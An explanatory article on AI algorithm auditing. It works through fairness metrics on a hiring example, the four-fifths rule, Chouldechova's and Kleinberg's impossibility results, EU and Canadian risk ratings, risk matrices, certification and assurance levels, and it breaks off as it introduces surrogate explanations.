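# Algorithm auditing of AI systems: risk ratings, surrogate explanations and post-processing corrections

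## What an algorithm audit is and how unequal treatment is measured

An algorithm audit is a structured examination of an AI system against stated criteria such as safety, legality or fairness. The system might rank job applicants, set a credit limit or estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. An audit can take place before anyone relies on the system or after years of use.

Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, define auditing more broadly, to include monitoring and repairing a system as well as examining it. The process ends in assurance, which is a declaration, backed by evidence, that the system meets a stated standard. They list four qualities for an auditor to check. The system should not leak personal data (privacy), should be safe and hard to tamper with (robustness), should make decisions that users and developers can understand (explainability),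 and should not treat people or organisations unfairly (fairness). These qualities can conflict. For instance, stronger privacy protection may make it harder to find out whether a system harms one group more than another, because the auditor has to know who belongs to which group.

Audits also differ in who does them. In an internal audit, the organisation's own staff examine the system. In a commissioned audit, the organisation pays an outside firm and agrees the scope with it. In a third-party audit, a regulator, university group, newspaper or other outsider examines the system without answering to those who built or use it. Koshiyama and colleagues distinguish only between internal and external audits, which groups the hired firm with the newspaper, although the two are paid by different people and may differ greatly in their freedom to publish.

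Three tools recur in algorithm audits. A risk rating grades a system by the harm it could do, often to decide how closely to check it. For a surrogate explanation, the auditor trains a simple, readable model to imitate an opaque one, then reads the simple model. A post-processing correction changes a trained model's outputs or decision thresholds but not the model itself.

### A hiring example

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to screen 1,000 applicants from two groups, and the auditor knows which applicants were qualified. In real hiring, auditors rarely know this, because nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done the job.

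| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Truly qualified | 300 | 160 |
| Selected | 300 | 120 |
| Selected and truly qualified | 240 | 96 |

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. It is 300/600 = 0.50 for group A and 120/400 = 0.30 for group B. Dividing a group's rate by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratio, which is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 for group B. Subtracting group A's rate from group B's gives the statistical parity difference, 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, where the minus sign means that group B does worse. The sign depends on the order of subtraction, which varies by convention. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a review of fairness methods by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), uses formulas with the opposite order, which would give +0.20 for the same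 system. Readers of an audit report therefore need to know which group comes first to interpret the figure.

Both comparisons need only each applicant's group and the decision made about them. This makes them easy to carry out, which is one reason why rules such as New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, rely on the impact ratio. But neither comparison measures whether decisions reflect merit, so a system that selected applicants at random could score perfectly on both.

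Measures that take merit into account are calculated separately for qualified and unqualified applicants. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the system accepts, which is 240/300 = 0.80 in group A and 96/160 = 0.60 in group B. The system therefore rejects 60 of group A's 300 qualified applicants and 64 of group B's 160. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the system accepts, which is 60/300 = 0.20 in group A and 24/240 = 0.10 in group B. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, so group B is worse off on both measures.

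When both rates are the same in every group, the system satisfies equalized odds. The average odds difference condenses the distance from that condition into one number, the mean of the two gaps:

½ × [(0.10 − 0.20) + (0.60 − 0.80)] = −0.15

Averaging can hide gaps with opposite signs. If group B's false positive rate were 0.40 instead of 0.10, the two gaps would be +0.20 and −0.20. The average odds difference would then be zero, even though the system was much worse at telling good candidates from bad ones in group B. An auditor who reports the average should report the two rates alongside it.

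### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for unequal treatment that auditors apply to AI systems comes from American employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other federal bodies jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group, and the guidelines do not extend to age or disability.

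The hiring system fails the four-fifths rule because group B's selection rate is 0.30, below the threshold of 0.40, which is four-fifths of group A's rate. The system selected 120 people from group B and needed to select 160 to reach that threshold.

The EEOC text allows exceptions to the rule in both directions. A gap wider than the rule allows may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made a group's applicants different from its usual ones. If five of ten applicants are selected from one group and three of ten from the other, the impact ratio is again 0.60, but one more selection from the second group would raise it to 0.80. In the example with 1,000 applicants, chance is a poor explanation because the difference between the two selection rates is more than six times its standard error.

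A gap within the rule's limit can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. For example, if groups of 60,000 and 40,000 applicants have selection rates of 0.50 and 0.48, the impact ratio is 0.96, well within the limit, but the difference is again about six standard errors. Whether two percentage points matter in practice is a question of judgement that a statistical test can't settle.

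Under the guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for example by showing that test scores predict job performance. The guidelines also direct employers choosing between two substantially equally valid procedures to use the one with less adverse impact.

It is uncertain how long the guidelines will last. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), though they remain in effect. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans job discrimination, and disparate-impact liability covers practices that disadvantage one group more than others, even if nobody has shown an intent to discriminate. The opinion argues that the guidelines push employers to make decisions by race to keep their figures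 level across groups. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines. Final action is projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Rescission would not change Title VII, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims. Meanwhile, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion can complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for gaps between groups.

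### Why the measures cannot all agree

The system is unfair by every measure so far, but the employer can reply that it is fair by precision. Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of selected candidates who are qualified. Of the 300 people selected from group A, 240 were qualified, and of the 120 selected from group B, 96 were, so precision is 0.80 for both groups. A selected candidate is equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from, so a hiring manager has no reason to trust one group's shortlist less than the other's.

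Neither side has made an arithmetical mistake. The measures are tied together, and a few lines of algebra show how. Let p be the share of a group that is truly qualified, N the group's size, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. The system then selects TPR × p × N qualified people and FPR × (1 − p) × N unqualified ones. Among those selected, the ratio of unqualified to qualified is (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of precision. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and rearranging gives:

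FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A, p is 0.50, so the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. For group B, p is 0.40, so the right-hand side is 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.10. Both results match the counts.

If the precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups but p differs, the last two factors are equal and the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ. The only exception is a system that never selects an unqualified person, which makes both false positive rates zero. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this result from the identity while examining the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The two sides in that dispute had relied on different measures.

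The table shows what group B's figures would be if they matched group A's on two measures at a time. Group A's figures are the same in every row.

| Group B's results | TPR | FPR | Precision | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, for comparison | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| As the system stands | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Matched on TPR and precision | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
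| Matched on TPR and FPR | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Matched on selection rate and precision | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each correction creates a gap in another measure. The last row is the most demanding because, to equalize both selection rates and precision, the system would have to find every qualified person in group B while still missing a fifth of those in group A.

The table also limits what the employer can excuse. Because the groups differ in the share qualified, some inequality is unavoidable, but the present system has more than that. Matching on true positive rate and precision would leave a gap of about seven points in false positive rates and none in true positive rates; the actual gaps are ten and twenty points. An employer who cites the impossibility result in answer to an audit still has to explain the rest. (Whether any real model could reach the better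 figures depends on how much information the applications contain about group B's candidates.)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that output probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people from a group who receive a score of, say, 0.7, seven in ten should turn out to be positive cases (here, qualified).
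- Balance for the positive class: qualified people should receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people should too.

All three can hold together in only two situations, when prediction is perfect or when the groups have the same share of positive cases.

Calibration implies that the average score in a group equals p, the group's share of qualified people. The two balance conditions require the average score of the unqualified, x, and that of the qualified, y, to be the same in both groups. Then for each group (1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy both equations only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The conflict comes from the ratio p/(1 − p), as it does in the identity for yes-or-no decisions.

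Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a set of scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the shares are close to equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so human recruiters who assign probabilities to candidates face the same constraint.

The theorems do not establish which measure an auditor should prefer, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation. The case for calibration is that without it the same score means different things in different groups, which gives whoever uses the scores a reason to treat the groups differently. The case for balance is that people who are alike in the relevant respect should fare alike, whatever their group. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates are well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for them, but hard to justify for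 predicting reoffending. She calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Reporting a single fairness figure therefore involves a moral choice, which a competent auditor will state and explain.

### Fairness between groups and between individuals

The measures above compare groups. Another approach is to check whether similar individuals receive similar treatment. Benítez-Peña and colleagues give the usual formal condition, which is that for any two people, the difference between their outputs should be no more than a fixed multiple of the difference between their relevant characteristics. In symbols, d(outputs) ≤ L × d(characteristics), where d measures distance and L is a constant. A special case of this condition compares a person only with an imagined double who is identical except for the protected attribute (the characteristic, such as sex or race, on which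 the law restricts unequal treatment). The two should get nearly the same output.

The hiring table cannot show whether the system meets either test, because it holds counts and no individuals. Suppose the system scores applicants out of 100 and selects everyone above 65. An applicant from group A and one from group B, alike in every relevant respect, each score 62, and it rejects both. That is like treatment, and it is compatible with the whole gap in selection rates. If the employer lowers the cut-off to 60 for group B alone, the rates move closer together, but of these two near-identical applicants one now gets the job and the other does not. (Any hard cut-off strains the condition a little, since it separates a 64.9 from a 65.1; the condition fits scores better than yes-or-no decisions.)

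Treating similar people alike becomes a more controversial ideal once someone has to define "similar". An employer might count two people as similar if they have the same years of unbroken employment, which would treat a parent who took three years out to raise children as different from an equally skilled colleague who did not. Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue more generally that if the characteristics or the distance measure used to compare people carry past bias, treating individuals consistently can preserve it. They add that applied work has mostly relied on group measures, partly because suitable similarity measures are hard to specify. Group measures need only the protected attribute, the decisions and, in some cases, the true outcomes.

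### What a measured gap leaves open

An impact ratio of 0.60 describes a system's decisions but doesn't explain what produced them. The gap can still be split into three factors, because a group's selection rate equals p × TPR/PPV, the share qualified times the true positive rate, divided by precision. Group B's values relative to group A's are 0.80 for the share qualified, 0.75 for the true positive rate and 1.00 for precision, which gives 0.80 × 0.75 / 1.00 = 0.60. Even if the system recognised qualified people equally well in both groups, at the same precision, the ratio would only reach 0.80, exactly the four-fifths threshold.

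This arithmetic does not identify causes. The 0.80 could reflect real differences in training, an advertisement that drew unsuitable applicants from group B, or a faulty measure of who is qualified. If "qualified" means "rated highly by past managers", and those managers underrated group B, then p is biased, and so is every measure calculated from it. The 0.75 could arise because the model learned from too few examples of group B, or because it penalises something harmless that is common in that group. Even an accurate score with a single cut-off will produce such a gap if many of group B's qualified candidates fall just below the cut-off. The system may also be only one stage of the selection process. When the whole process shows an adverse impact, the EEOC guidelines call for a separate look at each component.

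The ratio also does not establish that anyone has broken the law. The Office of Legal Counsel sets out three steps in a disparate-impact case under Title VII. First, the complainant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Raw figures alone are not enough even for the first step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a claim based only on workforce statistics, because a workforce can be unbalanced for many innocent reasons.

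What the second step requires is disputed. The 1978 guidelines call for a formal validation study, whereas the Office of Legal Counsel holds that a rational link to a valid business purpose is enough. At this stage in the hiring example, the employer would probably point to the equal precision, and the complainant would point to the 64 qualified people from group B whom the system rejected and ask whether another system would have selected them.

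A ratio that shows no disparity proves just as little. Title VII forbids rejecting any individual because of race or sex, and a system could do that repeatedly while selecting every group at the same rate.

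## The view that audits should rate and certify risk, as financial audits do

A single fairness figure is not enough to judge an AI system, so someone has to weigh it with other evidence and reach a verdict that outsiders can use. Some argue that a profession modelled on financial auditing should do this. Its members would test AI systems against published standards, rate the risk they find and issue certificates that customers, regulators and insurers could rely on.

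The proposal first appeared in a 2021 preprint. Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven set it out in *Algorithm Auditing* (2022), and Koshiyama and colleagues expanded it in a longer article in 2024. They divide the work into four activities: development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. In the hiring example, the employer would build the system and document its data and design choices (development). An auditor would test it (assessment) and report the gap in true positive rates. The employer might then gather more training examples from group B or change the cut-off (mitigation). Either change produces a different system, so the auditor has to test again before declaring that it meets the agreed standard (assurance).

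In the assessment, Koshiyama and colleagues check each of their four qualities (robustness, fairness, explainability and privacy) at five stages, from collecting data to running the finished system. For fairness, an auditor would look at whether the data represents both groups, what limits the developers placed on the model in training, how the finished model treats each group, and whether that treatment changes in use. In a summary of the article for the OECD's AI website, they add a fifth quality, efficacy, which is how well a system does its intended job, particularly on new data.

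### The case for a profession

People affected by an AI system can rarely inspect it. Company disclosures help only partly, because some of the evidence is confidential and much of it takes expertise to interpret. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can examine the evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for this arrangement for companies that build the most capable models. They point out that companies already share sensitive information on these terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories.

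Koshiyama and colleagues expect billions of algorithms to come into use, far more than regulators, universities and newspapers could investigate one by one. With a shared standard, auditors can run the same tests on many systems, and a hospital choosing between rival products can compare the results without commissioning an investigation of each.

Certificates would give buyers those results in a form they can use. Koshiyama and colleagues consider certifying whole systems, single aspects such as privacy, companies' "responsible AI officers" and individual engineers. These certificates would guarantee different things, since a certified engineer can still build a discriminatory system, and a system that is hard to tamper with can still leak personal data.

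Insurance could help keep auditors honest, because an insurer that covers losses from faulty or biased systems will lose money if it bases its premiums on overly favorable audits. Koshiyama and colleagues think such cover could become mandatory for companies that automate decisions. But insurers have this incentive to scrutinize audits only if their policies clearly cover AI losses. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude such losses.

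Some of the people who argue for this view would profit from its adoption. Koshiyama and Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, which sells audits and assurance of AI systems and is listed among the affiliations in the 2024 article. Their prediction that auditing will grow exponentially is partly about their own market, so it deserves more suspicion than their framework, which readers can judge for themselves. Several of Brundage's co-authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research.

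The comparison with accountancy is weakest on standards. Financial auditors have rules for when to count a sale as revenue, but no such rule settles which fairness measure an AI auditor should use. Two honest auditors could disagree about the hiring system, one passing it for equal precision and the other failing it for unequal selection rates. The remedy is to name the standard on the certificate. Koshiyama and colleagues accept that assurance covers only the laws or frameworks the auditor tested the system against.

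### Rating a system by its use

The EU's AI Act rates systems mainly by what they are for. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, depicts the tiers as a pyramid: prohibited practices at the top, then high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and a large unregulated base. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the rules into a series of questions, which two legal experts checked. In simplified form, they run as follows:

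1. Does the Act apply? It covers systems sold or used in the EU, or whose outputs affect people there, with exceptions such as military use.
2. Is it an AI system, which infers its outputs instead of following only fixed rules?
3. Is its intended use a prohibited practice, such as social scoring?
4. Is it a product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party check under EU product law? If so, it is high-risk.
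5. Is its use on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes parts of employment, education and law enforcement? If so, it is high-risk unless it qualifies for an exemption, which is never open to systems that profile people.
6. Does it interact directly with people, generate synthetic content, recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data? If so, it has transparency duties, even if it is also high-risk.

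The hiring system is rated high-risk at the fifth question because it evaluates job applicants and profiles them in doing so. The rating requires no measurements, so a competing product that selected both groups at equal rates would get the same rating as this one, which has an impact ratio of 0.60.

The same software can also get different ratings depending on how it is used. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute's 2026 study of German start-ups, gives the example of document analysis, which might be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing.

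Koshiyama and colleagues criticise cruder versions of this approach because, if everything in healthcare counts as high-risk, a simple chatbot for booking appointments may become too expensive to offer. The Act avoids much of this problem by listing particular uses within a sector. Their other objection, that a rating based on expected use cannot account for unexpected consequences, is harder to answer.

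### Scoring a questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have to rate the systems they use to make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps taken to manage it. A department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into service.

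Suppose a department plans to automate part of its decisions on benefit claims, and its answers give these scores:

| Risk area | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 31 | 52 |
| Data | 30 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 98 | 169 |

The raw score of 98 is 58% of the maximum of 169. That falls in Level III, "high impact", which runs from 51% to 75%. The department then adds up its mitigation score, which has a maximum of 77. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of that maximum (61.6, so 62 points in practice), the department deducts 15% from the raw score.

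With 61 mitigation points, the department gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III. One more point reduces the score to 98 × 0.85 = 83.3, or 49% of the maximum, which moves the system to Level II, "moderate impact". The 15 points still available above 62 would not reduce the score further.

Missing information can also lower a system's level, because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. If the department couldn't answer the questions about data that contributed 14 of the 98 points, the raw score would be 84, just under 50%, and the system would be at Level II without any deduction. The department can correct this in the second assessment if it has found out the answers by then.

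Adding up the areas' scores can also hide a severe problem in one of them. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision type, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points out of 169, or 36%, which is again Level II. A real project is unlikely to score zero in four areas, but the sum still gives questions about data slightly more weight than questions about impact on people.

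Systems at Levels II, III and IV must undergo peer review under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Requirements, including those on human involvement in decisions, grow stricter as the level rises. Scores from different years may not be comparable, because an earlier version of the questionnaire from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

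### Multiplying likelihood by severity

Many organisations rate risks on a grid. They put the likelihood of a harm into one of several numbered bands, do the same for its severity, and multiply the two numbers. (The "risk matrix" in the 2024 article by Koshiyama and colleagues is instead a table that sorts risks into known and unknown, technical and non-technical.) A grid is quick to fill in and can be used when exact figures are unavailable.

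Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that risk matrices can put risks in the wrong order. In a three-by-three matrix, for example, likelihood and loss might both run from 0 to 1, with each band covering a third of the range. Expected loss is the likelihood times the size of the loss.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Grid score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
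| Scheduling errors | 0.34 (band 2) | 0.34 (band 2) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.116 |
| Data leak | 0.32 (band 1) | 0.98 (band 3) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.314 |

The scheduling errors get the higher score, although the expected loss from the data leak is nearly three times as large. The two likelihoods are almost the same but fall on either side of a boundary, while the large difference in loss moves the data leak up by only one band.

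Risks with the same score can also differ widely. A risk with likelihood and severity both at 0.34 scores 4, as does one with both at 0.66, yet the second has almost four times the expected loss. Cox found grids least reliable when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that common harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. A grid can then do worse than ranking the risks at random. Many AI systems plausibly fit this pattern, making frequent small mistakes and occasionally causing a disaster.

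Using more bands reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On a ten-by-ten grid, the scheduling errors score 4 × 4 = 16 and the data leak 4 × 10 = 40, which is the right order. But if all four figures in the example were 0.3 times as large, the scores would again be 4 and 3, which is the wrong order. The finer grid moves the problem to smaller risks, where mistakes usually do less harm. When figures as precise as those in the table are available, multiplying them is better than using a grid. Without such figures, a grid can still separate obviously large risks from obviously small ones, but it can't settle close comparisons.

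### Monitoring with red, amber and green

Ratings made before launch go out of date as a system, its users and its data change. Koshiyama and colleagues therefore favour traffic-light dashboards. Someone chooses a measure, sets limits for each colour and recalculates the measure regularly. In one of their illustrations, a statistical parity difference between −0.1 and 0.1 is acceptable, so the hiring system, at −0.20, would fail.

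The rating colours have more than one meaning. On a performance dashboard, amber means satisfactory performance. In an audit, amber means that a system complies with the standard but performs poorly, and red means that it doesn't comply. A manager who read an audit's amber rating as if it were on a dashboard could mistake poor performance for satisfactory performance.

A rating based on few cases can also change by chance. Suppose the employer sets red below an impact ratio of 0.80, green at 0.90 or above, and amber in between. Each month it receives 60 applications from group A and 40 from group B, and selects 30 people from group A. The system's true long-run ratio is 0.85, so the correct rating is amber. At that ratio, the employer would select an average of 17 people from group B, but the number would vary by about three from month to month by chance. The light turns red at 15 or fewer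 selections and green at 18 or more, so it would show red in roughly three months out of ten and green in more than four, even if the system had not changed. Pooling several months of data would make the rating more stable, but would also delay the warning if the system got worse.

### Certifying the organisation

A company that updates its model every week cannot wait for a new certificate each time. One solution is to certify how it manages its AI work. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. The organisation decides which activities to include, assesses their risks and effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside body can then check the system and issue a certificate.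 A companion standard published in 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for these outside bodies, including their auditors' competence.

This kind of certificate is evidence that somebody is responsible for the hiring system and has a procedure for finding and handling its faults, but it is weak evidence about the faults themselves. The employer could measure the impact ratio of 0.60, record it, judge that the system's business value justifies it and keep using the system, all in line with its procedures. A company can also obtain a certificate for one part of its business and leave out another, so buyers need to check the scope.

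An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not create a legal presumption that a system complies with the AI Act. According to the European Parliament briefing, only harmonised standards do, which European bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU lists in its Official Journal. The first of these for AI, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

### Grading the audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. A three-week audit and a three-year audit may reach the same conclusion but deserve different levels of trust. An AAL grades the audit, not the company, so a highly rigorous audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safety practices are terrible.

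| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; internal documents, logs, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
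| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; compromised monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception by a well-resourced company | Very little, if it works as intended |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word, and people in some other fields would not call the result an audit. At AAL-2, they start to check the company's claims, for instance by rerunning a sample of its tests and confirming that the model they examine is the one the public uses. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might one day need it to check an agreement between the United States and China.

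They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI (models no more than about a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they knew of a few assessments at AAL-1 and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon.

The levels would show how hard the auditors looked, which ordinary certificates do not. Without that information, a statement such as "We found no evidence of dangerous abilities" means little. But nobody has yet tested whether two audit teams working at the same level would reach the same conclusion about the same company. So far, the case for the scheme rests on good reasoning and practice in other industries.

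### Whether people give the same system the same rating

There is little evidence on agreement, and almost all of it concerns the AI Act. In the best-known study, *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, applied drafts of the law to 106 business systems. It rated 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. The other 42 (40%) were unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could be between 18% and 58%.

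Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, while seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear. Some of the doubts were about the meaning of terms, such as whether an AI system counts as a "safety component" if a backup would prevent harm when the system failed.

This study recorded one project's doubts and did not measure agreement between separate raters, although it is often taken as evidence that people disagree about ratings. Its 40% figure may also be a poor guide to the current law. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which makes the ratings public, they predate the exemption for some listed uses, and a lack of information about some systems contributed to the unclear ratings.

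In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024) had several people classify the same eight cases under the draft law, first by reading the rules and then with a decision tree of 20 questions. The tree made people without legal training faster and more accurate, though some of that gain may have come from practice, since everyone used the tree second. For two of the four cases chosen as difficult, a social robot for autistic children and software that transcribes speech, the answer key listed two risk classes instead of one.

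Schnitzer and colleagues tested their questionnaire with 78 employees of a large international company, who used it to rate AI systems from their own work. In the main trial, 21 of 67 participants had difficulty with particular questions, and nine singled out the one on product-safety law. In an earlier trial with observers present, several people misread the question on prohibited practices, thinking about how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for. Because each person rated a different system, the study can identify likely sources of disagreement but cannot measure how much raters disagree.

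The largest newer study, by the appliedAI Institute, covers 628 German start-ups. Five language models classified the risk of each company's products by vote, using product descriptions, and two human reviewers checked the result. They could not classify 69 companies (11%). Of the remaining 559 companies, 142 (25%) had at least one high-risk product, well above the 5–15% of AI applications that the European Commission had predicted in 2021. The institute did not apply the exemption for some listed uses, so the real share may be lower.

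The models' rating matched the final one for 501 of the 559 companies, or 90%. This figure may be inflated, because the reviewers could see the models' answer before giving their own, and people tend to accept an answer that is already in front of them. The institute did not report how often the two reviewers agreed with each other before discussing a case. Of the 58 mismatches, 55 were companies the models had called high-risk. The reviewers kept that rating for 142 of the 197 companies that received it, or 72%.

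*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) reports the most direct test, though also the smallest, in which five experts rated the same two systems. All five rated a hiring tool high-risk. The other system was a segmentation tool, whose rating depended on the EU AI Act's rule about sorting people by biometric data. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell, so only three of the ten possible pairs of experts agreed on it.

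Two systems are too few to establish a general rate of agreement. But the contrast fits the other studies, in which people easily rated a use that the law names plainly and struggled when the answer depended on an undefined term or a missing fact. Worked examples should help with the undefined terms, and the European Commission included some in the draft guidelines on high-risk systems it published in May 2026. As DLA Piper (2026) notes, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

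### Ratings as a way to allocate scrutiny

Defenders of ratings can answer most of these criticisms by saying that a rating is meant only to identify which systems need closer examination, and that auditors measure harm during that examination. Hospital emergency departments similarly sort patients before diagnosing them.

How well this answer works depends partly on the cut-off. In the grid example, an organisation that examines every risk scoring 3 or more will look at both the scheduling errors and the data leak, so the wrong order does no harm. If it examines only risks scoring 4 or more, it will study the smaller risk and ignore the larger one.

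It also depends on which way the errors run. For choosing whom to examine, the language models in the start-up study did well: they flagged all 142 companies that ended up in the high-risk class, at the cost of 55 false alarms. A false alarm wastes some of a reviewer's time, whereas a dangerous system with a low rating may never get a review. (If the models and the reviewers overlooked the same high-risk company, though, the figures would not show it.)

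In the Canadian scheme, a scoring mistake matters more between Levels I and II than between Levels II and III, because systems at Levels II and III both require peer review and those at Level I do not. A raw score of 49 is 29% of the maximum, which puts a system at Level II. With 62 points for mitigation, the score falls to 41.65, or just under 25%, which is Level I. The department's own answers about its safeguards then remove the requirement for a peer reviewer, who might have questioned those answers.

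The defence fails when people use a rating for anything other than choosing what to examine. An insurer setting a premium needs an estimate of expected loss, which neither a colour nor a tier provides. A manager with money to fix one problem needs the risks ranked correctly. A customer who sees "low risk" on a certificate will reasonably take it as a finding about the product, even if the seller only answered a questionnaire.

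Low ratings are the hardest to justify on these grounds, since the inquiry usually ends with them. Koshiyama and colleagues, for example, would let low-risk applications simply go ahead. An auditor could test such a scheme by fully examining a random sample of the systems it had passed. If the auditor sampled 60 systems from a large number and found no serious fault in any of them, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty of the rest had one.

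## The view that a simple copy can explain an opaque model

A rating can direct an auditor to the hiring system, and the fairness measures can show that it rejects 40% of group B's qualified applicants, but neither explains why. Reading the model may not help, because the vendor may refuse to reveal it, and most readers would understand little of a model that combines hundreds of decision trees. Supporters of surrogate explanations propose reading a simple copy of the model instead.

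### What a copy offers

Surrogate explanations require little from the system's owner. Koshiyama and colleagues list them among the techniques available to an auditor who can send inputs to a model and see its outputs but can't inspect its workings. They give recruitment as a typical use of that level of access. Some copying methods need even less, just a table of past cases and their scores.

Because these methods use only inputs and outputs, they work on any kind of model. An auditor can copy two rival hiring products, one built on a neural network and the other on decision trees, and compare the copies directly.

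A copy can also protect trade secrets. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2020), in *Risk mitigation in algorithmic accountability*, suggest that a company unwilling to disclose its model could disclose a copy. They admit that outsiders would then have to trust that the company had copied the parts that matter, and they suggest elsewhere that a certified party could do the copying. Having an auditor make the copy avoids most of this problem.

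People affected by a model's decisions may also need reasons for them. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) notes that two American laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, set requirements for telling people the reasons for certain credit decisions. A rejected applicant can dispute a statement such as "you have less than three years of unbroken employment", but not a list of a million parameters. Unless the owner agrees to use a readable model from the start, there is often no explanation available without a simple copy.

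### Copying a whole model

A global surrogate imitates a model across all the cases it handles. An auditor could make one for the hiring system in four steps:

1. Send the system several thousand invented applications and record its decisions.
2. Train a small decision tree to predict those decisions from the contents of the applications.
3. Run the tree on the 1,000 real applicants and count how often it agrees with the system. The share of agreements is the tree's fidelity.
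4. Read the rules off the tree.

Suppose the result is a tree with three branches:

| Branch | Applicants | Tree's decision | Selected by the system | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
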